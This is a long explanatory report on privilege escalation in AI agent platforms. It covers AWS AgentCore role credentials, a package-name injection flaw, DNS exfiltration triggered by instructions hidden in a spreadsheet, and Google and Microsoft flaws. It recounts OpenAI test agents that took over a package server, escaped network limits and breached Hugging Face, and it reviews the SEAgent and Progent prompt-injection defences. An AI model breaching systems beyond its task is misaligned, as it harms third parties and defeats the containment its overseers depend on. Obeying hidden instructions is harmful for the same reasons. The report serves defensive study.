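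The interpreter is a confused deputy here. No program has malfunctioned, and each permission list looks reasonable by itself. An administrator who reviewed only Omar's list would find nothing about customer orders.

Omar could also copy the role's temporary credentials and use them on his own computer until they expire. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* notes that AWS would then log his actions as the interpreter's.

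### Intended behaviour or an escalation path?

Sonrai reported to AWS that code in an interpreter could reach the metadata service despite a filter meant to stop obvious attempts. According to Sonrai, AWS replied that this access was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for configuring roles properly. This follows from AWS's shared responsibility model, in which AWS secures the underlying machines and customers secure what they run on them. AWS also published the page on credentials management in response to the report.

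That page tells customers to "avoid privilege escalation" by giving the execution role no more privileges than the users who can invoke the resource. AWS and the researchers therefore agree on how the credentials work, and both call it privilege escalation when the role is too broad. They disagree about whether the service itself needs to change.

Amazon sees no flaw to patch, so customers have to restrict access themselves. The shop could remove the interpreter role's access to the order files, or let only people who can already read those files run code in the interpreter. The researchers also want customers to restrict access, but Sonrai argues that AWS should make this easier.

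Amazon has a good case for the basic design, because an agent needs credentials to do its work and Amazon's ordinary virtual machines have supplied them in the same way for years. BeyondTrust makes the same comparison and concludes that an attacker who takes over a role with narrow permissions gains only those permissions.

Amazon's rule is harder to apply to a whole agent than to a code interpreter. The shop's refund agent has to read every customer's orders, and its program is supposed to limit what each caller gets. Someone who can run commands in the agent's machine bypasses that program, so permission to run commands needs much stricter control than permission to talk to the agent. In its security advice, AWS likewise says that not everyone who can invoke an agent should be able to run arbitrary commands.

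The researchers have a stronger case about the tools AWS gave customers. In 2025, Sonrai complained that AgentCore had no resource policies, which are rules attached to a resource that show in one list everyone who may use it. In December, Kamino (2025) noted in *I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* that AWS had added them for Runtime and Gateway, AgentCore's managed entry point for agents and tools. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now also lists Memory, but not Code Interpreter, where Sonrai found the problem. A company can still restrict interpreters with a rule for its whole AWS organization, but an ordinary developer usually can't set one.

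AWS's own starter toolkit also automatically created roles that went against Amazon's advice. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an agent with such a role could run code in every interpreter in the account, including any with a more powerful role. It could also download other agents' packaged software, which could contain the identifier of an agent's memory. An attacker could use that identifier to read or alter that agent's stored conversations.

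BeyondTrust separately reported that the toolkit's default role could read every storage folder in the account and every secret the account kept in Amazon's password store. AWS told Unit 42 that these automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. But many developers start with the default role and may not replace it once the agent works.

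### An unchecked package name

Omar needed permission to run code, but a flaw in Amazon's development kit could have given similar access to someone with no AWS permissions. This could happen if an application passed that person's text to the vulnerable function.

The kit, a Python package called `bedrock-agentcore`, has a function that installs extra Python packages in a Code Interpreter. The function inserted the package names into a shell command, so a crafted name could change what the command did. SQL injection is the same kind of mistake, but in a database query instead of a shell command.

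AWS needed two attempts to fix the flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) explains that the function checked names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. An attacker could make it fetch packages from a server of their choosing or expose files in the sandbox. Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that the flaw also let an attacker run shell commands. In April, AWS released version 1.6.1 with a rule for valid names, but the rule was too loose, and Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher who had found the first flaw, bypassed it.

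AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) covers the second flaw, which could let a remote user with a login run arbitrary commands in the interpreter. AWS fixed it in version 1.18.1 and published the bulletin on July 23. The kit now passes each name to the shell as plain text and has a stricter rule for valid names. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) scores the flaw 7.3 under CVSS version 3 and 8.4 under version 4.0. A company that installed version 1.6.1 in response to AWS's June bulletin on the first flaw would still have been exposed to the second.

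The flaw and the role design form a vulnerability chain. The crafted name lets the attacker run code inside the interpreter. If the customer has attached an execution role, that code can collect the role's credentials, and the attacker can then do whatever the role allows in the cloud account. Without a role, the attacker controls a temporary machine with no cloud credentials to steal, but any data in the session is still at risk.

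The flaw mattered most in applications that restricted the code an interpreter would run but let a user or a model choose the packages. If an application already ran whatever code a user requested, an attacker had much the same access without the flaw. Prompt injection could still give an attacker the same credentials after the kit was updated. AWS advises companies that can't update not to pass untrusted or model-generated package names to the function. Neither bulletin mentions attacks.

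### How isolated was Sandbox mode?

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that Sandbox mode did not fully isolate Code Interpreter, although AWS had originally described the mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". Customers might expect network isolation to protect a powerful role, because stolen credentials are less useful if they can't leave the machine.

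The mode blocked ordinary internet connections but allowed programs to look up the addresses of public websites. Code in the sandbox could hide small pieces of data in these lookups, and an attacker's server could hide instructions in the replies. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, hidden instructions in a spreadsheet led an agent to run such code, which read sample customer records that the interpreter's role could access. Unit 42 independently found the same gap and reported it to AWS in November 2025.

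Amazon's response changed several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the gap, and AWS reproduced it three days later |
| November 1, 2025 | AWS deployed a fix |
| November 17, 2025 | AWS said it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a better one |
| December 23, 2025 | AWS said it would change the documentation instead |
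| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| April 15, 2026 | AWS blocked the technique |

In a public statement included in BeyondTrust's account, AWS said its services were operating as expected and that Sandbox mode allowed lookups so that code could reach S3, Amazon's storage service. But AWS had scored the problem at 7.5, and it closed the gap in April, a month after publication. That change suggests that AWS could keep access to S3 without allowing lookups of every public name. The original description of Sandbox mode was also wrong, whether or not the behaviour was intended. A customer who relied on it might have given the interpreter a more powerful role than they would have given one with internet access.

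AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as giving "limited external network access". Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that lookups for names outside S3 no longer work, but shows that code in the sandbox can still exchange data with storage that belongs to other AWS customers, including an attacker, even if the interpreter has no role. Sonrai calls this intended behaviour rather than a vulnerability. It recommends VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls, and a rule that allows access only to named storage folders.

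Network isolation would not have stopped Omar in any of these modes. He calls the interpreter through AWS, which returns the output to him, so his program can deliver the order files without an internet connection.

Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service answered requests that had no session token, as version 1 of the service does on Amazon's ordinary machines. AWS has required tokens for newly deployed agents since February 14, 2026. As in the Chainlit case, requiring tokens helps against request forgery but not against someone who can run code in the machine.

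### Google's Dialogflow CX and Microsoft's Entra

Google and Microsoft had related problems, but in these cases the vendors changed the service itself.

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Developers can add their own Python to a chatbot in sections called Code Blocks. In *Rogue Agent* (2026), the security company Varonis describes a flaw it found that allowed an attacker to use Code Blocks to insert persistent malicious code and copy customers' conversations.

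SecurityWeek reports that all agents with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project ran that code in one shared environment managed by Google. Code from one agent could alter files that the others relied on. An attacker who could edit a single chatbot could therefore read other chatbots' conversations and send customers false messages, such as a request to re-enter their password.

Varonis says an attacker could take over "every agent in the same GCP project". The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* limits this to agents that used Code Blocks, which fits the mechanism better because only those agents shared the environment. The attacker also needed permission to edit one of them, so the likely attackers were malicious insiders and people who had taken over a developer's account.

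The environment had a metadata service too. SecurityWeek reports that Varonis could use it to retrieve access tokens for an account managed by Google. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first patch in April 2026 and a complete fix in June. Google controlled the shared environment, so customers couldn't have separated it themselves.

Google had already fixed a different privilege escalation in the same product with a server-side update in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes how developers who could edit an agent's webhooks (its connections to outside services) could make the webhooks use the token of Dialogflow's own service account, which raised the developers' access from one agent to the whole project. Unit 42 also found that Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine granted overly broad permissions by default. A compromised agent there could read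 data elsewhere in the customer's project and restricted source code in one of Google's own projects.

Microsoft's Entra ID controls who can log in to a company's Microsoft cloud services. Its Agent ID Administrator role is meant for managing the identities of AI agents. *When Your "AI Agent" Role Can Take Over Every Service Account*, a second-hand account in the newsletter The Default State, reports that someone with this role could add login credentials to any service principal, including those unrelated to agents. They could then log in as that service principal and use its rights, including any administrative rights it had. Microsoft patched the flaw.

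| Service | What the attacker could already do | What else became accessible | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Run code in an agent's machine or interpreter | Everything its execution role could reach | Customers, by narrowing permissions |
| Dialogflow CX | Edit one agent that used Code Blocks | Other such agents in the project | Google, by changing the shared environment |
| Entra ID | Manage agents' identities | Service principals unrelated to agents | Microsoft, by correcting the role's limits |

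AgentCore differs from the other two because its boundaries worked as AWS designed them. In Dialogflow CX, permission to edit one chatbot should not have given control over another. In Entra, the role was meant for agents but also reached other programs' accounts. Customers could have limited who held these permissions, but not corrected what they allowed.

### Controls on code, roles and stolen credentials

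Companies that use AgentCore should first find out who can run code in it. The command permission is easy to grant by accident, because any policy that allows all AgentCore actions includes it. BeyondTrust notes that AWS's ready-made full-access policy does so. It recommends denying the permission across the organization except to an approved list of identities, and checking who can assign roles to AgentCore. Sonrai likewise sees no reason, outside of testing, for anyone to call an interpreter except the agents that need it.

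Some companies place Gateway in front of an agent to check every request. AWS warns that this works only if callers can't reach the agent directly, so a company should configure the agent to accept requests only from Gateway.

The simplest safeguard is to attach no role to an interpreter that doesn't need access to AWS, such as one that only draws charts from data in the request. If code does need a role, the company should create one for that job rather than reuse another. BeyondTrust explains that AgentCore's components can all use the same role, although their needs differ. For example, Gateway may have to read stored passwords, which an interpreter doesn't need to do.

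For predictable tasks, Sonrai also suggests that developers write a small function that performs one fixed operation and have the agent call it through Gateway, instead of letting an interpreter read storage freely. In the shop example, the function could return monthly sales totals without giving the interpreter access to the order files. The agent becomes less flexible, but someone who can run code in the interpreter can no longer read those files.

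AWS's default logs omit much of what an investigator would need. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in an account, logs the creation of an interpreter by default but not its use. To log its use, customers must turn on records called data events and pay to store them. AWS's *Execute shell commands in AgentCore Runtime sessions* says that CloudTrail records who ran a command and when, but doesn't mention this extra step. CloudTrail's record also omits the command itself. AWS stores commands in a separate log by default for Runtime and Harness, but customers have to set up that log for Code Interpreter. BeyondTrust found that Browser provides only general information about each session, so an investigator can't see whether someone used it to steal credentials.

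A company can also watch for the use of stolen credentials. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* (July 2026) raises an alert when an AgentCore role successfully calls an AWS service it hasn't used in the past seven days. It ignores services that agents normally need, such as those for running models and keeping logs. If a charting agent's role starts listing virtual machines, someone may be using its credentials to explore the account.

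Despite its name, the rule doesn't check where a request came from, so an investigator has to compare the request's internet address with those AgentCore normally uses. New features can cause false alarms, and the rule matches only roles with certain names, so a company that names its roles differently must adjust it. It can also miss a thief who uses only familiar services. If the shop's agent reads the order files every day, the rule would not raise an alert when Omar read the same files with copied credentials.

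When an alert is genuine, Elastic advises ending the role's active sessions, replacing any secrets it could reach, and reviewing everything it did since the first unusual request. The Hacker News (2026) advises Dialogflow CX customers to look for misuse from before Google's fix by checking who can edit chatbots, searching the logs for unexpected changes, and confirming that someone approved every Code Block.

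## OpenAI and Hugging Face: when several controls depended on one package server

In Dialogflow CX, one chatbot's code could affect other chatbots because they all ran their code in the same environment. OpenAI gave each run of its test agents a separate container, but many of those containers relied on one package server, which supplied them with software packages. In the summer of 2026, test agents at OpenAI gained administrator rights on that server and later reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

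Most of what is known about OpenAI's defenses comes from the technical report it published in late August. The company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings.

### The intended design

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The research environment had three main parts that were meant to keep such tests contained:

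- Each run had its own container, in which the agent could use tools such as a command shell and Python.
- The containers got software packages from an internal server instead of contacting public package registries. This server ran Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, which OpenAI hosted itself.
- Central rules limited outbound network traffic, separately from the container. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web content through a centrally controlled cache.

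The package server was a reasonable compromise because many tasks require installing software, and a local copy of public packages is more reliable and reduces direct contact with the internet. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it called the environment "highly isolated" and said the only permitted network access was for installing packages through this server.

### One credential and one server

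OpenAI had chosen to share one Artifactory credential among many of the containers. Suppose the online shop tests fifty agents in fifty containers, all using the same credential for a package server. If one agent misuses it, the server's login records don't show which agent did it. The shop also can't cancel that agent's access without cutting off the other forty-nine. With a separate, short-lived credential for each run, the shop could identify the agent and cancel only its access.

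Agents only needed permission to download packages in order to install them, but the shared credential also let them write to the server without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its timeline. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) warns that agents can exploit even a leftover upload credential, and advises companies to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach.

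The shared Artifactory server was a bigger problem than the shared credential. A package server must accept requests from the containers and fetch packages from outside, so it connects two networks that the other controls are meant to separate. A flaw in it could defeat the outbound limits for every container that used it, even though the containers were separate from each other. An administrator of the server could also replace the packages it supplied, which would affect runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

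### Alerts, repairs and disclosure

| Date in 2026 | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| July 5 | After another monitoring alert, responders investigated an outage of the package server and found that agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
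| July 5–6 | OpenAI made its first repairs, brought a rebuilt server online and reported the flaw to JFrog. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent system, without knowing whose it was. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity linked to the package server led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down ExploitGym. |
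| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies connected their investigations. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. |

The monitoring tool raised its first alert a day after the agents gained administrator rights, so the main failure on June 27 was in the response. OpenAI doesn't explain why it let the run continue. One possible reason is that people expect a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking, so they can easily dismiss a real problem.

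OpenAI had also received an earlier warning around May 26, when an internal team noticed that agents had internet access they should not have had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company now acknowledges some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI discovered the compromise on July 5 because heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable. Agents that put less load on it might have kept their access longer.

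### Why the first repairs were not enough

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the types of requests agents could send to it. These were sensible repairs for the flaw responders had found, but Artifactory had other, unreported flaws, and the containers could still reach it. By July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents had internet access again. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

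Removing a shared credential also does little if a server accepts requests without a login. Artifactory allows this through its Anonymous Access setting, which is off by default. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* warns that when the setting is on, attackers could combine several of the flaws JFrog fixed in July into a critical attack. OpenAI doesn't say how it had configured the setting, but it says parts of its server's cache were readable anonymously.

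A somewhat longer pause would probably not have prevented the second failure. JFrog released its fix for the first flaw on July 15 and a larger set of fixes on July 27, almost three weeks after OpenAI resumed testing. OpenAI could have avoided relying on those fixes by removing the server or putting a separate barrier between it and the internet. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment only after the July 19 alert.

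OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' activity in early July. They repaired a compromised server without recognizing that the agents might look for another way through it.

### JFrog's patches

JFrog maintains several versions of Artifactory at once. These were its main security releases for the two newest versions available that summer:

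| Release date in 2026 | Versions | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | 7.146.27 | Artifactory now checks token signatures more strictly. The flaw, CVE-2026-65616, let ordinary users obtain administrator rights. |
| July 27 | 7.146.34 and 7.161.15 | JFrog fixed nine flaws, including an unsafe deserialization and three server-side request forgeries. |
| August 12 | 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 | JFrog fixed 22 flaws across the two versions, including CVE-2026-66384, which let a logged-in user write outside the intended cache folder. |
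| August 25 | 7.146.36 and 7.161.19 | JFrog fixed four flaws across the two versions, including another request forgery. |
| August 28 | 7.146.38 and 7.161.20 | JFrog fixed CVE-2026-82329, a critical flaw that could give administrator rights to someone without a login. |
| September 5 | 7.146.39 and 7.161.24 | Artifactory no longer accepts plugins installed remotely unless an administrator allows it. |

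JFrog updated its cloud customers' servers, but companies that host Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, had to install the new versions. OpenAI says its models identified several Artifactory flaws during its review. JFrog doesn't say how many of the flaws fixed in these releases OpenAI reported, so the whole list can't be attributed to the incident.

JFrog's security advisories rate CVE-2026-66384 as only medium severity, although agents had exploited it on OpenAI's server. OpenAI says this exploitation did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that CISA added CVE-2026-66384 to its KEV catalog in late August, along with CVE-2026-53362, a Linux kernel flaw that agents had used on July 19 to gain higher privileges on OpenAI's systems.

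The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes reports of attacks using the critical flaw fixed on August 28, and CISA listed the flaw on September 2. Neither JFrog nor the Canadian agency connects these attacks to OpenAI's agents. Companies that had installed the July fixes to guard against a similar incident had to update again to fix this flaw. On October 26, JFrog released fixes for further high-severity flaws but withheld the details to give customers time to install the fixes.

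JFrog presents its response as a model of fast repair. It says OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't specify the event. If it means the discovery on July 5, the claim is hard to reconcile with the public releases, because the first fix came out ten days later and other flaws were still open. JFrog may have given OpenAI private fixes, but neither company describes any. Fast patches are valuable, but patching every flaw known on July 7 would still have left the unknown ones open.

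### Hugging Face's repairs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. OpenAI's later report adds that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster, a group of machines managed together.

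Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also introduced stricter admission controls, the rules about what may run on a cluster. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

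Narrow permissions limited the damage in at least one part of the intrusion. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine and could read information about it, but the cluster denied its requests for broader information and stored secrets. Other agents obtained more powerful credentials, so this limit did not protect Hugging Face as a whole.

### Controls that fail separately

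On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required every workload in the research environment to use a small virtual machine. It initially denied all outbound network access. It also cut off the containers' access to Artifactory, then removed the server. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had carried out most of the intrusion.

OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. Two controls are independent if the failure of one doesn't weaken the other. Only then can a company multiply their separate chances of failure to estimate the chance that both fail. The outbound limits on OpenAI's containers were not independent of the package server, because a flaw in that server could provide a way around them.

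The new architecture assumes that an attacker may already control any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, with separate network limits around the sandbox and the whole cluster. Independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. In the shop example, an attacker who took over the package server would still face a firewall that the server's administrator account could not change.

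High-risk workloads can still use a service that stores copies of web content. That service could become another shared weak point, so its safety depends on the barriers around it. OpenAI says this is why it is isolating, restricting or replacing such supporting services.

OpenAI staff are now also expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. This rule would have helped on June 27 only if staff had treated unexpected behavior in a hacking test as a real problem. OpenAI says its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. Parts of the plan were unfinished in August, including a tool to stop tests quickly across the company.

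### Test settings and products

OpenAI stresses that the agents ran under different conditions from its commercial products. The main model was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, with reduced safeguards. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The tests also lacked the standard instructions and the automatic review available in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In that review, a second model checks any tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs.

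After the incident, OpenAI repeated some of the tests with the instructions and software it uses in Codex. In preliminary results, models compromised systems outside their task less than one percent as often as with the simpler research setup. OpenAI also ran the automatic review on records from the incident and found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

These results suggest that the same models would be much less likely to attack other systems when run inside Codex. But Codex's safeguards affect only what an agent attempts, so they don't make a shared package server any safer. A company that runs an OpenAI model in its own agent framework doesn't automatically get Codex's instructions or its review of tool calls, and would have to add similar safeguards itself.

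## Access rules for individual agent actions

In Codex's automatic review, a second model decides whether a risky tool call may run, but an attacker may be able to mislead that model too. Several research groups have instead built systems that check each call against written rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called SEAgent. It is a mandatory access control framework, which means the agent cannot change the rules it is under, whatever it reads. SEAgent's rules resemble those of SELinux, which provides mandatory access control in Linux.

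### The smallest set of actions

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by what the user asked for. Let q be the request, T_q the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, and T_a the actions that agent a takes at some step. The agent escalates at that step if

∃ τ ∈ T_a : τ ∉ T_q.

The agent escalates if it takes any action that the request did not require. An action here is a tool call or a message to another agent, including its details, so opening the wrong file counts as escalation even if the agent used the right tool.

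The usual definition asks only whether someone crossed a permission boundary, whatever the user asked for.

Suppose Maya, a buyer at the online shop, asks an agent to summarize one email from a supplier. The smallest set contains a single action, opening that email, because the summary is just a reply to Maya. The two definitions disagree about several things the agent might do:

| What the agent does | Outside the smallest set? | Crosses Maya's permission boundary? |
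|---|---|---|
| Opens the supplier's email | No | No |
| Opens another of Maya's emails by mistake | Yes | No |
| Follows an instruction hidden in the email and forwards Maya's price list to a stranger | Yes | No |
| Follows a hidden instruction and opens a salary file that Maya may not see | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the salary file because Maya asked for it | No | Yes |

The third row best supports the new definition. Maya is allowed to send her price list to anyone, so checking her permissions would not stop the theft. But the new definition does not account for what the user is allowed to do, as the last row shows. If a user asks for forbidden data, reading that data becomes part of the smallest set, so a company still needs ordinary permissions.

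The second row describes a mistake, which most people would not call an attack. Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents escalate privileges only when outside input prompts them to. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy.

The definition doesn't explain how to find the smallest set. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning they imagine a source that always knows the right answer, and they acknowledge that the set is often unknown in advance. It is uncertain even for Maya's request. If she doesn't identify the email exactly, the agent has to search for it. If the email says the new prices are in an attachment, a good summary may require opening the attachment, but nobody would know that until the agent had read the email. An investigator could apply the definition afterwards, but software can't check a call against the set if nobody has written it down.

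### How SEAgent decides

SEAgent doesn't try to work out the smallest set. It looks for dangerous paths between sources of information and tools, using labels that developers assign beforehand. Each tool has five:

- Object: whether the tool works on the local system, an external service or a physical device.
- Action: whether it reads, writes or executes something.
- Sensitivity: low, moderate or high, according to the harm it could do.
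- Integrity: whether its output is trusted or unfiltered.
- Privacy: whether its output is general or personal.

Agents have an integrity label, and the document databases they search have both integrity and privacy labels. Both kinds of label come from older computer security models. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a related defence, explains that the Bell–LaPadula model keeps sensitive data from unauthorized destinations, and the Biba model keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input.

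While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases, and adds a link whenever one passes information to another. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent checks the paths leading to the call against its rules. Each rule describes a path, sets conditions on the labels along it, and specifies whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call.

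Ji and colleagues tested four rules, all of which deny calls:

- After an external tool returns unfiltered data, the agent may not write or execute anything of moderate or high sensitivity.
- After a highly sensitive tool returns personal data, the agent may not send email.
- After a document database returns unfiltered data, the agent may not use any tool above low sensitivity.
- An unfiltered agent may not use any tool above low sensitivity, either directly or by asking another agent to do it.

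In Maya's case, the email reader is an external tool with unfiltered output and sending email is a moderately sensitive action, so the first rule stops the agent from forwarding the price list. SEAgent can apply this rule without detecting the hidden instruction or inferring what Maya wanted, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

But if Maya asks the agent to summarize the email and send the summary to a colleague, the path is the same, so SEAgent blocks that too. SEAgent's rules can also check a call's arguments, so the shop could add a more specific rule that allows messages to its own staff. None of the four tested rules checked arguments. The rules also miss some actions that the definition counts as escalation. If the hidden instruction told the agent only to open another file, the first rule would not apply, because it covers writing and executing but not reading.

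SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's working memory after each request, so that an old web search doesn't block unrelated work later. A separate model selects any earlier material needed for the next request, and SEAgent restores the links between that material and its sources. If Maya asks the next day for a payment based on the supplier's email, SEAgent restores the email with its "unfiltered" label and blocks the payment. The model can select stored items but not rewrite them, which makes it hard for an attacker to use this step to remove a label.

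The agent can't change the rules, but the user can. When a rule requires a decision from the user, one option is to allow that pattern permanently. The tests didn't measure how often people would approve dangerous calls, since all four rules denied calls outright.

### Attacks stopped and work blocked

Ji and colleagues measured attacks with two public tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases across banking, travel, office work and the workplace chat service Slack, according to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026). InjecAgent has simpler tasks, and Ji and colleagues extended it with attacks hidden in document databases. OpenAI's o1 model proposed labels for the tools, and people corrected them.

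With no defence, 39.14% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that separates tools from each other, reduced this to 0.82%, and SEAgent reduced it to zero. SEAgent also stopped every attack in the extended InjecAgent test, where success rates without a defence ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the attack category. In the same test, 43% to 55% of attacks on IsolateGPT succeeded when its central planner read a poisoned document.

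There is much less evidence on multi-agent systems. Ji and colleagues found no large test for these systems, so they demonstrated one case. A third-party web-browsing agent containing malicious instructions told a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent traced the path from the unfiltered browsing agent to the lock and denied the call.

These results depend on correct labels. On InjecAgent's 80 tools, the o1 model and the human reviewers agreed least about sensitivity, with a score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. For example, o1 rated a tool for opening web pages low-sensitivity, but the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing pages. Under the lower rating, none of the four rules would normally have restricted that tool.

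Ji and colleagues measured legitimate work on API-Bank, a different set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. They first rewrote each conversation as a single request and ran SEAgent without its memory, then used the original conversations with the memory on. The table gives the share of tool calls that were correct, including their arguments:

| Tools needed for the task | No defence, single request | SEAgent, single request | No defence, conversation | SEAgent with memory, conversation |
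|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

Ji and colleagues describe the overall loss with memory, from 73.0% to 68.3%, as modest. On tasks with two tools, however, the number of correct calls fell by a third, and they don't explain why.

In the single-request test, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but their labelling instructions class anything published on public channels as unfiltered, and anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages.

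The low number of blocked tasks is also only partly reassuring, because many API-Bank tools work on local data and the first rule applies only to data from external tools. An email assistant, by contrast, regularly reads text from strangers and often has to act on it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* recommends that comparisons of defences report both security and useful work. Ji and colleagues report both, but for different tasks, so their results don't show how much legitimate work in AgentDojo the rules would have blocked.

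In tests with several agents, the checks took less than 0.006 seconds on average. The memory adds more overhead. On the API-Bank conversations, it increased the text the models processed by about a third and the average time per task from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. On longer tasks in travel planning and mortgages, SEAgent processed 32% to 39% less text than an ordinary system because it didn't carry the whole conversation forward. That saving comes only from the memory, because another model simulated the tools in those tasks, so Ji and colleagues did not label the tools or enforce any rules.

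### Progent's list for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit an agent to something close to the smallest set of tool calls it needs. For each request, a model drafts a list of permitted calls, and Progent blocks all others. SEAgent instead allows any call that matches no rule.

Progent's rules cover a tool's name and its arguments. For Maya's request, the rules might allow the agent to open emails from the supplier's address with a particular subject. The agent couldn't forward the price list because no rule allows it to send email. The model drafts the initial rules using only the request and the available tools, before the agent has read any outside text, so instructions hidden in that text can't influence those rules.

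The list often has to change during the work. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to do the tasks described in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The email then asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, which requires more tools. The model proposes a new list, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P allows, Progent accepts the new list P′ automatically only when

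A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when the new list permits nothing that the old one did not. Anything broader needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. An attacker may fool the model into proposing a broader list, but the solver will detect the expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the lists. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another public test, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent still completed about as many legitimate tasks. Progent also worked with models that already resisted most attacks. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

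In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore prevented nothing in those runs, and the results mostly show how well GPT-4o drafted the lists. The first list alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so this reviewer would rarely have had to intervene.

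SEAgent's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo doesn't show that it is better than Progent, which had a rate of 1%. The two groups used different set-ups, and Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that they considered unrealistic. The difference is also small compared with how much legitimate work each system might prevent.

An independent test suggests that this drawback can be serious for Progent. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so it can plan most of them from the start. They wrote 60 harder tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. An average task takes about seven steps with 33 tools available, and the text from outside sources includes helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, as well as malicious ones.

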